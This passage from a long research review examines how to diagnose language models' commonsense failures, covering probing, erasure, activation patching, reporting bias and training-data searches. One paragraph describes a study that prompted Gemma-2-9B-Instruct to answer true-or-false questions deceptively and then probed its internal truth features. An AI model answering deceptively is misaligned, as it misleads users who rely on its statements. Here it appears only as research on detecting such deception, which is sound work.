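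Patching needs other controls. One is to copy the model's own state back in, which should change nothing if the procedure works. Another is to copy in a state from an unrelated question, which shows how often any foreign state changes the answer. A better control uses a state from a question that shares the fact but has a different answer. For example, someone is locked out in the rain, their umbrella is in the hall cupboard and a nearby shop sells umbrellas, so they should buy one. If a state from that question makes the model recommend the locksmith, the patch can't have worked by carrying over the word "locksmith". A state from a version with the umbrella in the shed should not have the same effect.

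The researcher also has to repeat any method on questions the model already gets right. A change to the hidden states that makes the model answer "locksmith" every time would correct its answer to the drawer version but make its answer to the shed version wrong.

### What erasure found in BERT

The erasure test goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties when it predicts words. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left, because a new probe can often find the same property in other directions. They stopped when no probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point. For 12 parts of speech, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden state.

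The table gives their results at BERT's last layer, in percent. BERT starts at 94% because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
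| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions, so BERT was using something correlated with part of speech. Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy, though six is a very small sample.

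The row for grammatical role is much weaker evidence than it looks. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, since it left only 30. In a second control, they gave BERT the correct label back and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had also removed other information.

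The result for phrase boundaries also doesn't show that BERT never uses them. When the researchers hid the word and erased the boundaries in the middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse, so BERT may use the boundaries only before the last layer. Erasing too early causes a different problem, because the method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from the rest. After the researchers removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Anyone who erases the key's location and sees no change should therefore probe the later layers again before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

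### When the hidden state and the answer disagree

The most interesting case for diagnosing a wrong answer is when a probe finds the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. Ding and Zhang (2026) studied this case in *Causal Tongue-Tie* with 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In each, the prompt states evidence that contradicts common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the model has to answer according to the evidence. They trained a linear probe on questions whose evidence agreed with common sense and applied it unchanged to these 80.

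The probe picked the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time in each of the nine models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (Ding and Zhang say eight models, but report results for nine.) The models' own answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models register the evidence internally but then answer according to common sense.

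The second half of that conclusion doesn't fit the numbers. The evidence always contradicts common sense, so a model that fell back on common sense would get every question wrong, not half of them. Several models instead answered "yes" to nearly everything. Two always did, and both scored 47.5%, the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes". Ding and Zhang cite that share as evidence against blanket "yes" answers, but it is the score that such answers would earn. The tendency to answer "yes" looks like the bias that Villuri and colleagues partly corrected by moving a threshold.

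The probe's success is also less general than it seems. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its label partly follows the question's format, and a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% on the others.

They then tried the three interventions on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For the erasure, they took 30 pairs of commonsense questions that swapped cause and effect, found the main direction in which the pairs' hidden states differed, and removed it. This cut the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions in a pair by 96.3%. Removing a direction found the same way from nonsense questions cut it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

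The direction affects the output, but this result was close to guaranteed. The researchers chose the direction because it captured most of the difference within pairs, and the model computes its output directly from the last layer, so removing the direction was bound to make the two outputs more alike. The direction might carry which event causes which, or just the order of the words. In another control, a method designed to remove everything a linear probe can read about the label cut the difference by only 21.6%, which is hard to explain if the direction mattered because it carried the label. The erasure also used commonsense questions rather than the ones the model was getting wrong.

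Moving the hidden state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because pushing every question towards the same answer would correct some answers and make others wrong. However, the share of "yes" answers also hardly changed, rising from 67.5% to 71.3% under the strongest push. With 80 questions, the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points.

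For the patching, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model got wrong and replaced the hidden state at the last position with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly.

| What replaced the hidden state | Errors corrected, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The question's own state | 0 |
| Its own state plus the average difference between donors and errors | 8 (19.0%) |
| The state from a random other question | 13 (31.0%) |
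| The state from a matched commonsense question | 24 (57.1%) |

They read the last row as showing that the donor's state is enough to correct more than half of the errors. But no layers follow the last one, so the patched model must repeat its answer to the donor question, whatever the new question is. The patch therefore "corrects" an error whenever the two questions have the same right answer. On yes-or-no questions that would be about half the time, which is within the uncertainty range of 43% to 71% for the 57.1% result. Patching an earlier layer would have been a better test, because the rest of the model would then have had to combine the donor's state with the new question.

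Even a flawless version of the experiment would test only indirectly for missing commonsense. The evidence was in the prompt, whereas in the car wash question the model has to supply the fact itself. A probe that finds the evidence therefore shows that the information was active, not that the model had stored it.

A simpler result from Ding and Zhang may be more useful. When they had Qwen2.5-7B choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way, it scored 98.8%. If that holds up, changing the answer format drew out what the yes-or-no question did not, without touching the hidden states. But their description of the scoring suggests that the right arrow was always option A, in which case a model that merely preferred A would score just as well.

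### When a probe and an intervention disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clearer example of the mismatch. They trained a small vision model to count black shapes. The model cuts the image into squares and computes a hidden state for each, plus a summary state from which it gives the answer. They used pairs of images where one had an extra shape, and copied the state of a shape present in both.

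In the middle layers, copying that state from the two-shape image into the one-shape run changed the count from 1 to 2, although the shape itself was the same in both. Yet probes read the total poorly from these states. In the last layers, probes read it with above 90% accuracy, but patching the states had no effect. Probes could read the total from the summary state from the middle layers on, but patching that state changed the answer only near the final layers.

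Huang and Chang suggest, tentatively, that in the middle layers the summary state is still collecting information from the squares, so a patched summary would soon be overwritten, while a patched square could still affect the count. By the last layers, the model no longer uses the squares. They tested one small model on 20 pairs of artificial images, and in pictures with more shapes the patches often moved the count only part of the way. Still, the results are a good reason to try several layers and positions before deciding that a language model doesn't use the key's location.

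A probe may also rely on features that matter less to the model than others do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

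Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The controls are better than in most such studies. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the model hadn't broken down. The probe's top 16 features made up 13.9% of the hidden state's length and the shared ones only 5.7%, so the size of the change doesn't explain why removing the shared features had more effect. On questions held back from the ranking, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

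The title overstates the result. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the information the probe read did affect the model. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features were responsible.

The share of factually correct answers also fell, from 40.3% to 33.0% in a set of 800 questions. Of those answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The equivalent for the locksmith question would be a feature that makes the model favour the spare key less in both versions. It would influence the answer but be unrelated to where the key is.

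### Facts that arrive too late

A model may fail because it computes the right fact too late, after the layers that could have used it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late*, on models that are now old, with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They selected cases in which the model could complete each step separately but not the full prompt.

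To see when the first step happened, they copied hidden states into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what the state represents. In Llama 3 8B, they recovered the intermediate name in 46% of cases, whether or not the final answer was right. The name appeared at layer 8.9 on average in the successes and 11.9 in the failures. It appeared later in the failures in four of the six models, though in one of those four the difference was only 0.2 layers.

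They then took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer of the same run, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. Its advantage over an ordinary patch is that the state comes from the same question, so the answer can't have come from another prompt.

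The success rate is generous, however, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 1-in-500 chance of producing the right name by luck, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a lucky guess at a name is probably rarer than that, but a fair comparison would try random changes over the same number of pairs. Answers that were already right stayed right in 100% of cases by the same lenient count, so that figure doesn't show whether the method damages correct answers. Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't practical for answering questions, and that letting a model reason in writing would be far more effective.

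The model could fail on the spare-key question in the same way. It might compare the prices in its early layers and work out only later that the drawer is behind the locked door. If back-patching, using layers chosen on other questions, corrected this answer without changing the answer to the shed version, the model would already have had the information it needed to answer correctly.

### Missing steps and supplied answers

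If written reasoning corrects an answer, some of what it adds may be in the hidden states it produces. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two small models solve school arithmetic problems step by step. They then copied single hidden states from that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering immediately without a copied state. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of the copied states led to the right answer.

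This figure also counts any success among many attempts. A solution of 170 tokens, tried at 16 layers, gives about 2,700 patches. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. Random vectors contain no information about the problem, so in those cases the disturbance alone was enough, perhaps because it made the model stop following the instruction to answer immediately and start working through the problem.

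Many of the real patches may have acted in much the same way. In Llama, states from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often (33.6%) than states from the last quarter (22.0%), although the answer normally comes at the end. States from verbs also succeeded more often than states from the numbers in a sum. We would expect both results if a patch mostly restarts the calculation and seldom supplies its result.

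A follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extends the work to 25 tasks. They include StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For each question, the researchers averaged the states whose patches had given the right answer ($c^+$) and those whose patches had not ($c^-$). They then rotated the last hidden state of the prompt, without changing its length, to point along

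$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B, above the 69% and 77% they reached with written reasoning. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 64% to 87% and from 69% to 92%. Rotating towards the failed states instead cut mean accuracy to 9% and 16%.

Sorting the states into successes and failures is a problem because it requires the correct answer. If patched states made a model answer "yes" or "no" roughly at random, selecting the ones that gave the right answer would produce a direction that simply means "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. Several results for the yes-or-no tasks are consistent with this. In Qwen, 51% of the patches on StrategyQA succeeded, about the rate expected from guessing. On a task about judging causes, a probe could barely tell successful states from failed ones (an AUC of 0.52), yet the directions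 built from them raised accuracy from 56% to 86%.

Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task is a useful control because a shared direction can't contain the answer to each question. The averaged direction brought no overall gain. But on the school arithmetic problems it raised Llama from 9% to 32% and Qwen from 20% to 44%, so there the models seem to have needed a push to work through the steps. On StrategyQA it lowered Llama from 64% to 45% and left Qwen at about the same level. The large gains from question-specific directions on StrategyQA therefore don't show that the models had the facts and were only missing a step. A separate predictor, trained to find each question's direction from the prompt without the correct answer, also brought no improvement.

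For the locksmith question, a researcher could take the donor state from the point where the model has written that the drawer is inside the locked house but hasn't yet compared the two options. A probe trained to predict the final recommendation should fail on that state. If it succeeds, the state already contains information about the recommendation, and patching it in would prove little.

### Reading the outcome

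The most informative successful patch would contain neither the answer nor outside knowledge. Suppose the model, when asked directly, correctly says that a person locked out of a house can't reach its kitchen drawer. The researcher copies a middle-layer state from that run into the locksmith question, and the model changes its answer to the locksmith. The same patch from an unrelated question doesn't change the answer, and a patch from a direct question about the shed leaves the shed version correct. Neither the direct question about the drawer nor the locksmith question stated that the drawer was out of reach, so the model must have stored what it needed to work that out, and its later layers could use the result once it was present. That would be strong evidence against a representational deficit and would place the fault in the step that should have activated the fact.

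Other successful interventions support weaker conclusions. If erasing a direction makes the model treat the two versions alike, the model was using something along that direction, which may be the key's location or anything correlated with it. Steering the model towards a supplied answer, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did, may work whether or not the model already represented the fact.

A failed intervention is weak evidence on its own. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position, made too small a change, or altered only one copy of information that the model stores in several places. It is stronger evidence when the same procedure works on similar questions that the model gets right. If patching transfers the location of an umbrella or a coat from one question to another but never that of the key, the key question differs from the others in some way that needs explaining.

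None of these results shows what the training text lacked, because an intervention acts on the trained weights, and different texts can lead to the same behaviour. One model might never have read about anyone leaving a spare key indoors. Another might have read hundreds of such stories but learned in fine-tuning to prefer whatever is free. Both could recommend the spare key, and the same patch could correct both, though only the first has a gap in its training text. Likewise, if no patch from the model's own runs works, the fact may have been absent from the text, or the model may have been too small to retain it.

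## Checking what the training text contained

To find out whether the training text lacked a fact, a researcher has to examine the text, which some developers publish. Searching for words can miss everyday facts because writers usually imply them without stating them. If a search finds nothing, the text may lack the fact or only imply it.

### Why people leave out the obvious

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, a short 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme, points out that people write about "a blue pencil" but are unlikely to mention "a yellow pencil", because readers expect pencils to be yellow. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to 1.9 million. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

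Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons: people leave out what the reader already knows or can work out, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation, and they write about what interests them. Their paper also lists facts so basic that text hardly ever states them, perhaps because people learn them by handling objects before they can talk. One such fact is that you can't grab something out of reach, which is very close to the fact needed to answer the locksmith question.

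Text can imply facts that it never states. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. So reporting bias distorts the counts but doesn't necessarily remove the information.

### From green bananas to yellow ones

Early language models seemed to reproduce the reporting bias in their training text. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared three models' scores for verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___" with how often people do those things in a lifetime. The mismatch, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 2.94 for raw word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking, but exaggerated the frequency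 of rare events such as dying.

This test was harsh because a model trained to predict text should score "The person is dying" by how often people write it, even if the model would correctly answer that people blink more often than they die. Shwartz and Choi also hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences, and the models restored 49–56% of them. But they counted Wikipedia's original word as correct, and the most common colour for "banana" in those sentences was green.

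Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, avoided this problem by asking crowd workers to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

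Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models, whose predictions correlated more strongly with the book counts (about 63, where 100 is perfect agreement) than with the human ratings (40–43). They concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn. Models also trained on images did better.

A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on much larger models, with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows results for the 198 objects with one typical colour.

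| | Typical colour correct (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts alone | 43.9 | 44.2 | 100 |
| RoBERTa (0.3 billion parameters, no examples) | 42.9 | 47.8 | – |
| PaLM (8 billion parameters) | 53.0 | 50.9 | 60.7 |
| PaLM (62 billion parameters) | 73.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 82.3 | 59.9 | 53.3 |

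Models in one family generally share their training data. If the three PaLM models did, then the text that left the smallest at 53% was good enough for the largest to reach 81%. The small model's errors would then mostly reflect its size, even though a search for "yellow banana" would have suggested a gap in the text. (The worked examples mattered too. Without them, the largest PaLM model scored only 53.0%.)

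The search counted only colour words directly before the noun. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned from longer descriptions, or learned that writers don't use words like "most" with unusual colours. The counts also came from books, not the models' own training text.

Colour may be an easy case. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, tested 16 kinds of relation after removing questions that appeared on the web with their answers in nearly the same words. A large GPT-3 model scored within the human range on about half of the relations but was weak on others, including relative size and whether one thing can contain another. Removing ready-made answers makes the test fairer, but it doesn't show whether the remaining text held enough information to work the answers out. The study therefore doesn't settle its own question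 of whether the limits come from the data or from the models' structure.

### What captions leave out

The strongest recent argument that missing data causes these failures concerns models that take images as well as text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions omit four kinds of information: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen after. A person captioning a photo of two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the arrangement mattered.

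To measure the omission, the researchers searched three sets of training data for keywords, such as "left of" for spatial information and "before" for time. They then read 100 matches for each kind of information in each dataset to estimate how many matches conveyed that information. For example, "Jeans under $25" contains a spatial keyword but no spatial information. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, 8.8% of captions contained a number word or numeral from two to ten, but only about 1.7% used one to count something in the picture.

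They also built four matching tasks in which a model had to pick the right caption for an image or, for counting, could give the number directly. The table shows the estimated share of each kind of information in the training data alongside the scores of models trained on it. All figures are percentages. People scored 100 on every task.

| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
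| Share of LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| Share of LLaVA-1.5's training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Score of LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Share of Molmo's training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Score of Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Score from guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

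OpenCLIP does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions deny something true of the object, such as "not red" for a red car, and a model that ignores "not" tends to pick one of those. The best closed models in the study did much better, with OpenAI's o1 scoring 97.6% on the spatial task and 64.7% on negation. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

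OpenCLIP's results fit the explanation well, since it did best on counting, the most common of the four in its data. The comparison between LLaVA and Molmo fits less well, because Molmo scored higher on both the spatial and time tasks even though its data had a smaller share of both kinds of information. Kamath and colleagues note that Molmo also learned from object coordinates, which their search left out. This may explain the spatial result, and it shows that a keyword count can miss relevant training data.

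Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions, larger models and more data brought no improvement on the spatial and time tasks and very little on negation, where the error rate stayed at around 87%. Counting improved, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores and raised the negation score only from 11.5% to 15.5%.

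There is strong evidence that scale alone won't fix OpenCLIP, but reporting bias may not be the only reason. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million, so the information was scarce but not absent. OpenCLIP also learns by matching each image to its caption within a batch, and it can usually match "a cat left of a dog" using only the cat and the dog. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this lets a model ignore words like "left" even when captions include them. LLaVA-1.5 learns differently, and its spatial score rose from 37.6% to 61.7% when the model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, though its other scores barely changed.

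In the most convincing part of the study, groups of annotators wrote captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions, and the researchers counted how many captions contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From COCO, an older dataset (none of the four requested) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| From LLaVA-1.5 (counts and positions requested) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
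| From Molmo's captions (counts and positions requested) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (all four requested) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Evidently, people can supply this information but leave it out because nobody has asked for it. Requiring longer captions is not a substitute for asking directly. When annotators had to write at least 50 words instead of 8, the spatial and counting information roughly doubled, but no caption included negation or time.

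Whether such captions would produce better models is mostly untested. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect them at scale, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting. The model scored 54.4% on the counting task, compared with 50.7% when only 6.9% of the same number of examples involved counting. The difference is 19 questions out of 507, so chance is hard to rule out.

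The percentages don't apply to models trained only on text, because a writer can establish where things are over several sentences without using any of the keywords. But anyone who wants more text about people locked out of their homes should probably ask writers to say what the person could and couldn't reach.

### How to search open training text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's training text conveyed that people locked out of a house can't reach the things inside. The four invented passages below show why this is hard to determine.

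| Passage | Conveys the fact? | Contains "locked out"? | Contains "key" and "drawer"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door had blown shut behind me. I could see my phone on the table, but I had to wait for Dan. | yes | no | no |
| She was locked out all night in her slippers, with her coat hanging in the hall. | yes | yes | no |
| Locked out of his email, he reset the password. | no | yes | no |
| He took the key from the drawer and opened the desk. | no | no | yes |

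An exact search for "locked out" misses the first passage and finds two others, one of which is irrelevant. A search for a sentence stating the fact itself, such as "people who are locked out cannot reach things indoors", finds nothing. A count of passages containing both "key" and "drawer" includes only the last one, which has nothing to do with being locked out.

Co-occurrence counts work much better for encyclopaedic facts than for everyday ones, because a passage that mentions both France and Paris often says or implies how they are related. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted co-occurrences of some 10,000 terms in about two trillion tokens. They counted within the sequences that the model processed in training, because a long document may be split across several sequences, and two terms at opposite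 ends of it then never appear together. They left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Most everyday facts have the same problem, since no single pair of words stands for a fact such as that a locked door puts the drawer out of reach.

String searches also miss mentions that use a different name. The Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may appear as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the people, places and other entities in all of English Wikipedia. They used the site's hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entries, and another that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. They also trained 12 small models on the labelled text so that they could trace which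 passages a model had processed by any point in training.

More than 97% of the passages retrieved by label were about the right entity, however many were retrieved. Precision was 84% for a search on the exact name and 27% for one that ignored capitals and included nicknames. But the labels identify entities that have their own Wikipedia pages, and a particular coat in a particular hall doesn't have one. Even if the program linked every key and drawer to a general entry for such objects, it would still find the fourth passage and miss the first two.

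Researchers can also search the training text for the test questions. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) searched for 1,267 questions from WinoGrande, a commonsense test in which a model picks one of two options to fill a blank. They found none in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and 22 in RedPajama, which they used as the training text of the first LLaMA models. Those 22 came from academic papers. The LLaMA models did not do statistically significantly better on them, though 22 questions are too few to detect a modest advantage.

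All the models did worse when Gevers and colleagues reworded the questions. LLaMA 65B, for example, fell from 77% to 67%. Memorised questions can't be the main reason, since so few were in the training text. The rewording also changed how the researchers scored the answers, and they acknowledge that this may explain the drop. Searching the training text for the questions is of limited use for diagnosing a missing fact. A match means that a correct answer may be memorised, but without one, researchers still can't tell whether the text conveyed the fact the question depends on.

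A better method for everyday facts would be to search broadly for passages about the situation, including terms like "shut behind me" and "locksmith", and have people read a random sample of the results. They would record whether each passage states the fact, implies it, shows someone acting on it or contradicts it. Like the hand-check of caption keywords, this method misses any passage that contains none of the search terms. Reading passages chosen at random from the whole training text would give a rough idea of how many relevant passages the search misses, but only if those passages are fairly common.

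### Why frequency does not settle the matter

Models do better on encyclopaedic facts that appear more often in their training text. In Gottesman and colleagues' models, accuracy on factual questions tracked the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked the popularity of either one's Wikipedia page.

Merullo and colleagues found a similar link with the models' internal representations. They tested whether a single linear formula could replace the model's computation for a whole type of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. If the formula is good, researchers can use it to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The success of such edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. Success was reliably high once a type of fact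 averaged about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, and about 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. If model size explains the difference, a fact can be too rare for one model but common enough for another trained on similar text. But these thresholds are averages over types of fact, and a model may store a fact without representing it linearly.

Neither correlation shows that frequency itself is what helps, because frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways:

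- **Wording.** Writers express a frequent fact in more ways. Among facts with over 1,000 co-occurrences, Gottesman and colleagues found that the ones their largest model got right had a higher share of passages naming both the subject and the answer outright, instead of using a phrase like "the team" for one of them.
- **Related facts.** Text that often mentions France and Paris together also says a great deal about French government, museums and railways, from which a model could infer the capital.
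- **Difficulty.** Kamath and colleagues observe that models count small groups better than large ones and that captions mention small numbers more often. But two objects are also easier to count than nine.

How often a fact appeared in the training text was also far from decisive in Gottesman and colleagues' results. During training, their largest model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

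The more writers can expect readers to know an everyday fact, the less often they may state it, even if thousands of passages depend on it. A low count of explicit statements is therefore poor evidence that the training data was inadequate. Finding many passages that convey the fact is better evidence that the data was adequate, though the text may still lack examples of people using the fact to make a decision. To show that a gap in the training text caused the failure, researchers would have to retrain the model on altered documents.

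### Models with closed training text

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders depend on the developers' reports. According to Gevers and colleagues, OpenAI reported finding about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande questions in GPT-4's training data. Nobody outside the company could check that figure or run a different search.

If a model's weights are public, researchers may be able to estimate some of what its training text contained. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training text from how well the linear formulas worked. The predictor gave good approximate results on a different model with different training text. But it needs access to the hidden states, so it can't be used through an ordinary chat interface, and they tested it only on terms from factual relations, such as bands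 and their singers.

Open collections of web text are a rough substitute for a closed model's training data. If they contain many passages about people locked out of their homes, the training data probably does too, provided it covers much of the web. The model may have been trained on such passages even if the open collections contain few, because the developer could have bought or commissioned them, or added examples in fine-tuning.

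The model's own answers are often the best evidence available. If it correctly answers the paired direct questions about the drawer and the shed, its training supplied either the fact or enough to infer it. If it fails them all and a larger model from the same family succeeds, the smaller model may have failed because of its size. That inference holds only if the developer trained both models on the same text, which outsiders usually can't confirm.

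## What experiments with controlled training text have found

To find out whether something about the training text caused a failure, researchers train otherwise identical models on different text and compare them. Most of these experiments use small models, because training is expensive, and many use invented facts, because a model can't have learned those anywhere else.

### A hundred thousand invented people

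Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The attributes were random, except that the employer determined the place of work. Each person had a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute. They trained a 124-million-parameter model, with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model what a question looks like, but the answers about the people in the test had to come from their biographies.

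A model trained on one biography of each person answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, while a model trained on five, each with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6%. The facts, architecture and training settings were the same. The table also includes three intermediate versions of the text. Its last column gives the accuracy of a probe for the employer, described below.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions correct (%) | Employer readable before any attribute appears (%) |
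|---|---|---|
| One, sentences always in the same order | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4 | 21.4 |
| Five, reworded, always in the same order | 41 | 5.5 |
| Five, not reworded, in random orders | 70 | 97.0 |
| Five, reworded, in random orders | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The first model had memorised its biographies. Given the text up to an attribute, it correctly predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. But more than half of its 9.7% accuracy came from birth dates, which always followed the name. It got about a third of those right. On the other five attributes it averaged about 5%, compared with about 3% for always giving the most common answer.

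A model more than five times as large still failed the test, even when the repetition was increased to 1,350 times per biography. It failed even after fine-tuning had taught it to answer questions about the other half of the people almost perfectly.

### Where the model kept the employer

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through the trained models and, at the point just before each attribute, trained a nearly linear probe to predict all six attributes from the last layer's hidden state. The first of these points comes after the person's name and the words introducing the first attribute, such as "was born on". For models trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly there 1.2% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common employer (1.5%). Its accuracy improved little until the point just before the employer, where it jumped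 to 99.5%. For models trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was already 99.9% at the first point. Another probe, given only the person's name, showed a similar pattern, and its accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned models' accuracy in answering questions.

The first model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the person's name, birth date, university and field of study together. This works for the biographies, where those details always come before the employer, but a question includes only the name. When the sentences come in a different order each time, only the name is certain to come before the employer, so a model learns to link the employer to the name.

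In a related experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs so that, for example, the university always came before the subject of study. Probes then predicted the subject much better once the university had appeared.

This failure is both a representational deficit and a training-data limitation. The model had stored the employer, because the biography text could elicit it, but in a form that the model couldn't use to answer a question. The training text caused the deficit, since more varied text removed it, even though a search of the original text would have found every person's employer. A test like Calderon and colleagues' passage test would have counted nearly all of these facts as encoded. Calderon and colleagues attribute recall failures to post-training, but here the pretraining text caused the failure, and none of the many fine-tuning settings that Allen-Zhu and Li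 tried fixed it.

The questions required an immediate answer, and the model might have answered correctly if it had been allowed to write first. The probe could recover the birth month perfectly at the first stopping point, so the model could perhaps have written out the whole biography from the name and reached the employer that way, much as Gemini-2.5-Flash named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the others.

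### How text about some people helped with others

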